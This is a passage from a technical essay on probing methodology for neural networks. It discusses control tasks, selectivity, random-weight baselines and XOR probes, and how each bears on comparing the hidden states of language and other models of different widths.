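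D is also different from width. It was about 35 in the trained network, and a random sample of about 200 coordinates worked nearly as well as all 2,048. The theory explains this result, because reading only M coordinates divides the SNR by √(1 + D/M), so going from 200 coordinates to 2,048 raises it by less than 8%. A model ten times as wide would gain little from this effect unless its classes also varied along more directions.

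Later tests, also on vision, found that dimension matters in some systems and not in others. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, trained four networks on visual puzzles and tested them on rules absent from training. The theory predicted the networks' errors well, but performance depended mainly on the distance between class centers and had no consistent relationship with D. In the network that generalized best, training increased the distance and reduced D. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that distance also explained differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex, while dimension explained the differences across most layers of deep networks.

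Higher dimension within a class can also be a disadvantage, because it lowers the manifold capacity that Chou and colleagues measure. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) explains that low dimension helps a classifier separate many familiar categories, while high dimension helps it learn a new one from a few examples. An increase in D with model size could therefore raise a probe's held-out accuracy when labels are scarce while making it harder for the probe to fit arbitrary labels to whole classes, the opposite of what the memorization explanation would predict.

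## Using control tasks and selectivity across model sizes

A probe can get test examples right by memorizing if the same words or names appear in both the training and test sets. To measure how easily a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training it a second time on random labels. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. If probes on wider models also do better on the random labels, memorization could explain part of their higher accuracy on the real ones.

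### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that annotators labeled with 45 different tags. Their method has four steps:

1. List the distinct words in the corpus. Linguists call these word types. "The cat saw the dog" contains five words but four word types.
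2. Draw a random tag for each word type. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stayed common.
3. Relabel the corpus. If "dog" drew "adverb", every occurrence of "dog" becomes an adverb, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels, test it on held-out sentences, and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

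The test sentences are new, but most of their words also occur in the training data. The highest score possible through memorization is therefore the share of test words seen in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

The probe receives only hidden states, and the state for "dog" changes from sentence to sentence, so the probe can't simply look words up in a table. The states for one word form a cloud, like those in Chou and colleagues' work on manifold capacity. A control task gives each cloud a random label and measures how well a probe predicts that label for unseen members of the cloud.

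The same idea works when there is no fixed list of labels. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word of the sentence.

### Hewitt and Liang's results

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. The table shows their first-layer tagging results in percent.

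| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These four probes have nearly identical accuracy on the real task, but their control accuracies differ by almost 29 points. The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task and could memorize nearly every word's random tag, so the gain is weak evidence of nonlinear information about parts of speech. The rank-10 probe reads only ten weighted sums of the state, instead of one for each of the 45 tags. This restriction barely affected real tagging but made memorization harder.

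Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Training on fewer sentences did help for tagging, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. (Codelength turns this idea into a score.)

Control accuracy indicates how easily a probe could memorize labels for words, but not whether it did so on the real task. A control accuracy of 71.2% therefore does not mean that memorization accounts for 71.2 points of the real score. Hewitt gives a toy example in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work. Suppose a language has three parts of speech and a model's states distinguish only two groups of words. If the states also reveal each word's identity, a probe can memorize how to split one group in two, and will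 seem to have found all three parts of speech in the model.

Control tasks can also change which of two representations looks better. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Earlier studies had taken the accuracy difference to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer may instead reveal the word's identity more clearly because it is closer to the input, and that identity helps with tagging. Hewitt wrote that the selectivity result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

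Both layers are 1,024 wide, so the six-point difference in their control accuracies is not due to width. Control accuracy depends on how clearly the states identify each word as well as on how many coordinates the probe can use.

### Comparing models of different widths

To apply the method across model sizes, a researcher should use the same sentences, train-test split and random tags for every model, and repeat the procedure with several draws of the tags. Real and control accuracy should be plotted as separate curves against width. If real accuracy rises while control accuracy stays flat, easier memorization is an unlikely explanation for the rise. If both rise, memorization may have contributed. Even when the control curve is flat, useful random features, better factual knowledge or correlated cues could still explain the rise in real accuracy, because none of these helps a probe predict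 random tags.

Plotting only the difference can be misleading, as an invented example based on the previous section's Gaussian model shows. The example has 1,000 word types and two classes. Each word always has the same state, and every test word also occurs in training. In one version, the separation between the classes, s, is 1.5 at every width, so the concept is equally clear in every model. In the other, s² grows in proportion to width, so the concept is much clearer in wider models. The table gives the difference-of-means probe's accuracies in percent. I calculated the differences and ratios from the unrounded accuracies.

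| Width | Control accuracy | Fixed s: real accuracy | Fixed s: selectivity | Fixed s: error reduction | Growing s: real accuracy | Growing s: selectivity | Growing s: error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 76.3 | 95.2 | 18.9 | 0.80 | 95.2 | 18.9 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 84.4 | 96.5 | 12.1 | 0.77 | 99.1 | 14.6 | 0.94 |
| 2,048 | 92.4 | 98.1 | 5.7 | 0.75 | 100.0 | 7.6 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 1.00 |

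With s fixed, selectivity falls from 19 points to less than 2, although the widest model encodes the concept no worse. It falls because control accuracy has much more room to rise than real accuracy. The fall is a useful warning here, since memorization causes the entire four-point rise in real accuracy. But selectivity falls almost as far when the concept becomes more clearly encoded. Selectivity can never exceed 100 minus the control accuracy, so it has to shrink as memorization gets easier.

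The error-reduction columns use a ratio from Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

This ratio distinguishes the two versions of the example. It falls from 0.80 to 0.73 when s is fixed and rises to 1.00 when s grows.

The comparison between ELMo's two layers also depends on the measure. The first layer has higher accuracy, the second has higher selectivity, and both have an error reduction ratio of 0.90.

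When both errors are small, a little label noise can change error reduction a lot. Suppose annotators had mislabeled 2% of the test words in the growing-s example. Even a probe that always gave the correct answer would then have a measured error of 2%. At a width of 4,096, where the control error is 2.1%, error reduction would fall from 1.00 to about 0.07. The control task has no such noise, because its random labels are correct by definition. So I would report both accuracy curves whatever summary I used.

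Another option is to restrict the probes on larger models until control accuracy is the same at every size, then compare accuracies on the real task. Lowering the probe's rank works for 45 tags but doesn't restrict a two-class probe, which already uses only one weighted sum of its inputs. It needs a stronger regularization penalty or fewer input dimensions.

### Why shuffled labels are a different test

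Many papers cite Hewitt and Liang but give every example its own random label, usually by shuffling the real labels. "Dog" might then be labeled an adverb in one sentence and a noun in the next. A probe of any width scores at chance on average with these labels, as it does with the coin-toss labels in the previous section.

Shuffling the labels is still useful because it shows what score counts as chance, which isn't obvious when some labels are more common than others. A score clearly above chance points to a mistake, such as leaving test examples in the training set or choosing the layer by its test score. But shuffling can't measure memorization of recurring items, because their labels are no longer consistent and memorizing them doesn't raise the score. It can even miss duplicated sentences, since each copy may get a different label.

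*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that shuffles labels between sequences in three artificial tasks, including bracket matching. Average control accuracy was within 0.003 of the accuracy of guessing from position alone, while probes trained on the real labels for bracket matching were perfect. The paper calls the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity, but the result rules out chance and position effects, not memorization of recurring items.

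*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D and attributes any above-chance score on these answers to the probe's capacity. But if each question occurs only once, extra capacity can't raise the held-out score on the random answers, so selectivity is real accuracy minus about 25 points.

The same problem affects a comparison of model sizes by Liétard and colleagues. They probed the language models BERT and RoBERTa, each at widths of 768 and 1,024, for whether two countries share a border. Accuracy rose with size from 85.6% to 87.3% for BERT and from 81.7% to 84.3% for RoBERTa, and selectivity rose too. But accuracy on the control task, which used shuffled labels, stayed near 50% throughout, so subtracting it added almost no information about the effect of width.

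*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends that every probing study report a control-task baseline, but it describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs. A reader who followed that description could easily shuffle the labels and believe the result ruled out memorization.

Another solution is to test the probe only on words that were not in its training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, does this and argues that it makes control tasks unnecessary. The argument is sound for memorized words, since learning one word's random label doesn't help a probe predict another's. It is harder to apply to part-of-speech tagging, where a few common words account for most occurrences of some tags.

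For other datasets, the researcher has to choose which recurring element gets the random labels. In a set of true and false statements about cities, it might be the city, so all statements about the same city would share one random label. If the statements come from a few templates, each template could get a random label instead. A probe may be able to memorize the labels for templates but not for cities, so one control doesn't replace the other.

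### Selectivity in recent language models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) provides the widest comparison, covering 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. The probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). The control task gave each word a consistent random label, as Hewitt and Liang's did.

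Linear probes for inflection were so accurate on small models that they had little room to improve on larger ones. In English, averaged over layers, they identified past-tense forms with 95.6% accuracy in GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) and 94.8% in GPT-2 XL (1,600 dimensions). For plurals, the figures were 97.4% and 97.7%.

Selectivity did not rise with size in the clearest comparison either. Selectivity for German inflection at five depths was 0.289, 0.446, 0.577, 0.582 and 0.599 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.286, 0.357, 0.546, 0.574 and 0.597 in Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model, which is more than twice as wide, scored lower at every depth. Both models were trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

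We would expect this from the invented example if real accuracy is near its ceiling and control accuracy rises with width. But the selectivity scores alone can't show which accuracy changed, and they come from one pair of models in one language. Li and Subramani also used the same ridge penalty for every model, which can restrict probes of different widths by different amounts. I would not conclude from these results that larger models encode inflection less well.

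Selectivity for lemmas was near zero in every language. Li and Subramani took this to mean that models memorize word identities but learn general rules for inflection. A control task can't establish that. A word's form nearly determines its lemma, so both the real task and the control task require the probe to recognize individual words and attach a label to each. The probe should therefore score similarly on both tasks even if the model encodes lemmas very well.

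Selectivity is easier to interpret when width doesn't change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks it during the training of two models, including Pythia-410M. Scores on the control tasks changed very little compared with scores on the real tasks, so the rise in selectivity mostly reflected better performance on the real tasks.

Two tasks in that study had negative selectivity throughout training: predicting how far away a word's grammatical parent is, and predicting how deep the word is in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend heavily on context, while the control labels depend only on the word's identity, which is easy to read from the states. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily. The trend can therefore be more informative than the sign, and a model can have learned something about a concept even when selectivity is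 negative.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the method to models that reason step by step in text. They copied a hidden state from the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the state. States from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

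They used two controls to test for this. The first gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link to particular questions. The table shows average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks, always on questions the probe had not seen.

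| Model | Real labels | Random label for each position | Labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position explains some, but far from all, of what a probe could achieve. Results on some tasks are weaker than the averages. On multistep arithmetic, Llama's probe had an AUROC of 0.879, but the random-position control reached about 0.75. On causal judgment, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below its random-position control. The two models are too similar in size to show a trend, but the same controls would work across a wider range of sizes.

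### Is it wrong to penalize memorization?

The most thorough criticism of control tasks comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between a label T and a state R, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

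H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss, which can't be lower than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the state carries about the label, and better probes give tighter bounds. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, and the choice between saying the states encode the concept and saying the probe learned it is a "false dichotomy."

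Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks themselves. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words, which doesn't resemble language. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorizing, since people have to memorize words to know a language.

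Their framework is of limited use for comparing model sizes. If no two inputs produce exactly the same states, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its states, so the states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This would hold whatever the model's size, so mutual information can't explain why a linear probe does better on a larger model. The difference must lie in how easily the probe can extract the information.

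Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a meaningful question and recommend that future work define it more rigorously. Their own comparison of multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, shows why it matters. In theory, BERT's states contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, but the probes extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages. With limited data, even strong probes could not extract all the information present.

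The objection about memorization is reasonable if the aim is to find out what information is present, but weaker if the aim is to explain why a wider model scores higher, because easier memorization is one possible explanation.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction using the same mathematics. A probe's loss is

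H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. The loss can be low because the states are informative or because the probe has learned to use them well, and these correspond to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared control tasks with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which replaces the states with versions stripped of context. They derived nearly identical errors for the two methods and reported that the methods strongly agreed in practice across more than 10,000 probe settings. But the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that these are about as high as the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same method. This shows that all the criteria are noisy ways to choose a probe, and is weak evidence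 that the two methods are interchangeable.

### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy measures more than the probe, though Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe can learn a control task might suggest otherwise. Instead of a separate classifier, they trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, that makes GPT-2 itself output the part of speech. They compared this with ordinary probes on GPT-2 with its trained weights and with random weights. The table shows accuracy in percent.

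| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear classifier | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear classifier | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

The learned prefix had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it is the best of the three at memorizing. But when GPT-2 had random weights, the prefix scored about the same as always guessing the most common control tag, so its memorizing depended on what GPT-2 had learned.

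GPT-2's states contain information about word identity but not the random tags, and any probe needs word identity to memorize the tags. Hewitt and Liang already relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers and attributed differences in control accuracy to how clearly each layer identifies words. The finding therefore rules out treating control accuracy as a pure measure of a probe's capacity, but it doesn't invalidate selectivity.

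The linear classifier's control accuracy differed by 13 points between trained and random GPT-2, although both had a width of 768. So if control accuracy rises from a small model to a large one, the cause could be the extra coordinates, or the larger model could have learned to distinguish words more clearly. Probing untrained networks of both widths can help separate these causes, because their states get wider without any learning.

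## Comparing trained models with random networks of the same width

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so probing one as wide as the trained model shows how much accuracy width and architecture produce by themselves. If a probe scores 90% on a large trained model and 88% on a random network of the same size, training accounts for little of the result. If accuracy rises with width as fast in random networks as in trained models, the rise is not evidence of abstraction.

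### Four kinds of random baseline

Researchers build random baselines in several ways, and these baselines remove different parts of what a model has learned. In the table, word embeddings are the vectors that a model assigns to words or tokens before its first layer.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random initialization | Architecture and width | Everything the model learned |
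| Shuffled trained weights | Architecture, width and the spread of values in each weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights |
| Trained word embeddings under random upper layers | Architecture, width and what the model learned about individual words | What the upper layers learned |
| Random projection of word embeddings to the target width | Width and what the model learned about individual words | All processing of context |

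A trained model's advantage over a fully random network includes everything it learned about individual words. If the random network uses the trained model's embeddings, the remaining advantage includes only what the layers above them add, which is usually closer to what people mean by learning a concept.

Small details of the randomization can matter. If a researcher shuffles the columns of the embedding matrix in the same order for every word, the distances between words stay the same, so a linear probe on the embeddings scores the same as before. To remove the learned information, the researcher has to shuffle each word's vector separately.

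Fresh initialization can distort comparisons between models of different widths. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, drew most weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice. If such a matrix multiplies a vector whose d coordinates each have a variance of 1, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.02√d. This is 0.55 at a width of 768 and 1.28 at 4,096, so the layers of a wider random network add more to each token's original vector. Scaling the weights by 1/√d, as Wieting and Kiela did, keeps the layers' contribution relative to the original vector the same at every width.

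### Why random networks score above chance

A random network preserves a lot of information about its input. It gives each word a random vector and uses the same vector every time the word appears. These vectors are easy to tell apart in a wide network, because the cosine of the angle between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the width, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096. Most language models add each layer's output to its input, so traces of the original vector remain in the upper layers. A probe can therefore do well on any task that depends mainly on which words are present.

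Random layers also compute nonlinear features. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and suppose one unit outputs max(0, a − b) and another outputs max(0, b − a). Their sum is 1 exactly when a and b differ, which is XOR. Random weights rarely match these two units exactly, but any unit that weights a and b with opposite signs responds to their combination as well as to each input separately. A wider network has more such units for the probe to combine.

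Zhong and Andreas tested how much a linear readout could extract from a frozen random transformer with two layers and a width of 1,024. On one task, adding two numbers modulo 199, the readout got 47.9% of the training sums right but only 0.4% of the test sums, about the same as guessing. The random states contained enough information about the two numbers for the readout to memorize almost half the training set, but didn't contain the sum in a form that carried over to new pairs.

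When Zhong and Andreas also trained the embeddings and left only the middle layers random, test accuracy rose to 100%. A random baseline therefore needs frozen embeddings, because training them makes it a trained model.

The memorized sums are also a reason to compare scores on held-out data. For example, when Vargas and colleagues probed a random GPT-2, its scores were much closer to the trained model's on the probe's training tweets than on new ones.

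### Wieting and Kiela's random sentence encoders

Wieting and Kiela's study is the standard warning about comparing a wide trained network with a narrow baseline. They examined two well-known encoders that turn a sentence into one vector. InferSent learned from pairs of sentences that people had labeled by whether one implies the other. SkipThought trained for about a month to predict neighboring sentences.

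They compared these with three encoders that had trained word embeddings but no other training. The first was a random projection of each word's vector. The second was an untrained LSTM, a type of recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. The third was an echo state network, a random recurrent network in which the influence of earlier words fades. All three produced 4,096-dimensional vectors, as InferSent does. Every encoder had the same kind of linear classifier on top, and they averaged results over five random seeds.

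The random projection raised the accuracy of 300-dimensional word vectors on classifying questions by type from 81.5% to 88.8%, and InferSent scored 90.8%. Someone who compared InferSent only with the 300-dimensional vectors would credit its training with a gain of 9.3 points, but the random projection achieves 7.3 of those points without training the encoder.

The pattern holds across their ten tasks, which include sentiment, paraphrase detection and sentence similarity. The table gives each trained encoder's average advantage in points, calculated from their results. (Two of the ten scores are correlations multiplied by 100.)

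| Baseline | Dimensions | InferSent's advantage | SkipThought's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 300 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Best of the three random encoders on each task | 4,096 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

The last row is the one Wieting and Kiela report. It slightly favors the random encoders because it uses the best of the three for each task, but even the plain random projection removes about 40% of InferSent's apparent advantage. SkipThought's result is harder to interpret because its 4,800 dimensions should help it, but it used older word embeddings, and Wieting and Kiela suspected that it would have done much better with newer ones.

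Widening the random encoders to 24,576 dimensions raised the echo state network's accuracy on question types from 87.9% to 92.2%, higher than InferSent's. Accuracy usually increased with width, although the random projection encoder seemed to start overfitting on two of the similarity and inference tasks. Projecting InferSent's vectors to the same width for a fair comparison tended to lower its scores. Because this projection was linear, the wider vectors spanned no more dimensions than the originals.

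Training helped most on tasks that depend on word order. The random projection scored 97.1% at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, ahead of InferSent (93.5%) and SkipThought (79.9%). At detecting whether two clauses had been swapped, the best random encoder scored 63.1%, behind InferSent (65.8%) and SkipThought (68.9%). A random baseline is therefore hardest to beat for concepts that individual words reveal, such as topic or sentiment.

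Wieting and Kiela recommended comparing encoders at the same dimension, with the same classifier and the same word embeddings. Researchers studying model size usually can't follow this advice exactly, because the models they compare have different widths by design, but they can compare each model with a random baseline of the same width.

### How the gap depends on the number of labels

The advantage of a trained model over a random one also depends on how many labels the probe is trained on. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent language models with untrained networks of the same width (1,000 dimensions). The probes had one hidden layer, which made them more flexible than linear probes.

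The probes predicted the 45 parts of speech and 1,327 supertags in the data. Supertags are detailed labels for a word's grammatical role. The table shows the probes' percent accuracy on the best recurrent layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences and of an untrained network. It also shows the accuracy of a lookup rule that gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

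| Share of labeled sentences | Parts of speech: trained | Parts of speech: untrained | Parts of speech: lookup | Supertags: trained | Supertags: untrained | Supertags: lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

On parts of speech, the untrained network is only 3.2 points behind the trained one when the probe is trained on all the labels, but with 1% of the labels it is 20.3 points behind and does worse than the lookup rule. A second random network's results were within 1.1 points of the first's in every case.

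Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorizing combinations of neighboring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To check this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbors from its hidden state. These probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained model. Training had made the states less informative about exactly which words were nearby but more useful for predicting grammar from a few labels.

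The number of labels used to train the probe can even change whether the trained or untrained network scores higher. Zhang and Bowman also trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input. With all the labels, part-of-speech accuracy in the first layer of one autoencoder was 91.8%, below the untrained network's 93.7%. With 1% of the labels, the autoencoder scored higher, 80.1% to 74.5%. A researcher who used only the full dataset might have concluded that the autoencoder had learned nothing useful about parts of speech. Codelength, which is shorter when a probe learns from fewer labels, removes the need to pick one dataset size.

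Random baselines can also explain differences between layers. Earlier work on translation models found that the first layer was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman found the same difference in untrained networks, where the first layer scored 93.7% and the second 90.5%, so the architecture alone can produce this pattern.

### Two recent comparisons with opposite results

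The clearest recent case of a random network matching a trained one is in chemistry. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) probed SynFlowNet, a 2025 network that designs molecules by choosing a series of chemical reactions. Training rewarded it for molecules with a high drug-likeness score. Linear probes on its 256-dimensional states predicted that score with an R² of 0.586 and identified molecules containing halogens almost perfectly.

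These results passed two other checks. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, and probes trained on the real labels did almost as well when the test molecules had core structures absent from training. The researchers then built the same network with random weights and ran the same probes on the same 32,054 molecules. The random network's R² for drug-likeness was 0.581. Its R² was within 0.036 of the trained network's on all eleven properties and slightly higher for molecular size and weight.

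All eleven properties can be computed from a molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. Random layers preserve enough of that structure for a linear probe to work. Training changed the network, since only the trained version designs good molecules, but these probes couldn't detect the change. A S and colleagues used only one random network, although testing more is unlikely to make the gap of 0.005 important.

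Language models gave the opposite result in a 2026 study by Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*. They did not use linear probes. Instead, they looked at whether each coordinate of a hidden state was positive or negative, and scored how well that sign separated words for a concept, such as animals or emotions, from the rest of the vocabulary. If p⁺ is the share of the concept's words for which the coordinate is positive, and p⁻ is the same share for other words, the score is

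score = (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

They took the best coordinate for each of up to 175 concepts and averaged the scores.

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights | Concepts scoring at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 |

The chance score is higher than 0.5 here because the method picks the best of thousands of coordinates. For 50 randomly chosen words and 2,560 independent coordinates, the best score would typically be about 0.63. Extra width raises this slightly, to about 0.64 at 8,192 coordinates. Two of the random models therefore score no better than chance, and all three trained models score far above it.

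This study also used only one random seed, and a probe that combines coordinates could extract more from the random networks than any single coordinate can. Still, the contrast with SynFlowNet makes sense. A molecule's structure determines its weight, but neither the spelling of "sparrow" nor its position in a vocabulary indicates that it is an animal, so a model has to learn that from text.

### The dispute over XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

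A large gap between trained and random networks shows that training made a label easier for a probe to read, but not that the model learned the label as a concept. The best example began with an argument in early 2024 about whether language models represent XORs of unrelated features.

Rohin Shah, a coauthor of a Google DeepMind paper on probing, had suggested that if a model linearly represents two features, it may also linearly represent their XOR, even with no obvious use for it. He was talking about the setting of that paper, not every possible pair of features. Marks found the idea so implausible that he ran experiments to disprove it, which he described in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024).

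He took that paper's statements about cities, half of which contain "not", and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of others. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states at the final period, including one to predict the XOR of two features, "starts with Alice" and "contains not". This label is positive for Alice's statements without "not" and for Bob's statements with it. There is no obvious reason why a language model would need this category.

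If the model only added one vector for "Alice" and another for "not", the average states for the four kinds of statement would form a parallelogram. No linear probe could then get more than three of the four kinds right, for an accuracy of 75%. But Marks found probes with perfect or nearly perfect held-out accuracy for every XOR he tried, including the XOR of "true or false" and "banana or shed" at the end of random text. He conceded that Rohin had been right.

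Cover's theorem implies that a probe on activations of width 5,120 could have fitted any labels for the roughly 2,400 training statements. Its accuracy on held-out statements rules out mere memorization, but those statements belonged to the same four kinds as the training statements. The probe could therefore succeed by using a small, consistent departure from the parallelogram, without recognizing new combinations.

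Marks first considered whether the XORs might appear by accident, because the states are high-dimensional and pass through many nonlinear layers. He tested this by repeating the experiment on LLaMA-2-13B with the values in each weight matrix shuffled. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, since each word still had a consistent vector. But the XOR probe no longer exceeded 75% accuracy, and probes couldn't detect whether the statements were true either. The shuffled network is as wide as the original, so width can't explain the difference.

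One commenter objected that random weights are a poor test of this explanation. A trained model may develop general-purpose states that support many simple predictions, including useless ones, and there is no reason to expect them in a random network. Another commenter sent artificial vectors through ten random layers. XORs were unreadable when the input contained each feature once, but became readable when it contained many copies of each feature. Whether XORs are readable in a random network therefore depends on its input as well as its width.

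Several explanations remained for the trained model:

- It may contain many useful features that each correlate slightly with a combination such as "Alice and not". A probe could add them up to get the XOR. Marks thought this the most likely explanation, though he found it surprising that the result would be so accurate.
- The model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present. For instance, if the same attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) helps with both, they may compete for its output. Any consistent difference would be enough for a probe.
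- The model may compute many combinations in its early layers because it can't yet tell which of them later layers will need.
- Some combinations may be useful after all. Shah pointed out that XOR with "not" is what a model needs to work out whether a negated statement is true.

The dispute matters for probes of real concepts because an XOR can mislead them. Let a and b be two features with values of +1 or −1, so that their product ab indicates whether they match, which is XOR with its sign reversed. Suppose that the hidden state is

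h = αa·q₁ + βb·q₂ + γab·q₃

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Now train a difference-of-means probe for a on examples where b is always −1. In these examples ab equals −a, so the probe's direction is proportional to αq₁ − γq₃. Its output is a(α² + γ²) on the training examples but a(α² − γ²) when b is +1. If α equals γ, the probe is useless on the new examples. If α is twice γ, the output is 60% as large as before but still has the right sign.

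In Marks's data, XORs usually seem to be weaker signals than the features they combine. "Not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third principal components of the states, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth component onward. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" did less well on statements with it.

The experiment also gives reason for caution about random baselines in general. Probe accuracy on this XOR is about 25 points higher for LLaMA-2-13B than for its shuffled copy, which would be a large gap even for a real concept.

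Some of the shuffled network's scores were well below 50%. Marks attributed this to splitting a small, balanced dataset, where a country with too many true statements in the training set has too few in the test set. For example, if five of ten statements about India are true and the training set contains all five plus three false ones, both statements left for the test set are false. A probe that learns to associate India with truth then gets both wrong. This can push a random baseline below chance and exaggerate the trained model's advantage. Keeping all statements about a country in the same set prevents this.

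### Running the comparison across model sizes

A researcher using random baselines to study model size should build one for every model, with the same architecture, number of layers and width. The probe should use the same token position, examples and split as on the trained model. The researcher should tune the penalty and the layer separately for each network, on data outside the test set, because the best choices for a trained model may be poor choices for a random one. Each baseline needs several random seeds, perhaps five. Running these baselines takes much less compute than training models, since the random networks only have to process the dataset once.

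The quantity to plot against width is

gap(d) = trained accuracy(d) − average random accuracy(d)

along with the two accuracies themselves. If random accuracy stays flat while trained accuracy rises, width and architecture alone are unlikely to explain the rise. If both rise together and the gap stays the same, they may explain all of it.

A change in the gap between trained and random networks is harder to measure precisely than a single accuracy. With 500 test examples, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. Comparing the gaps at two sizes involves four accuracies, so the standard error of the change is about 3.6 points if their errors are independent. Scoring all four networks on the same examples usually reduces this error, but adding random seeds doesn't, because the test set stays the same.

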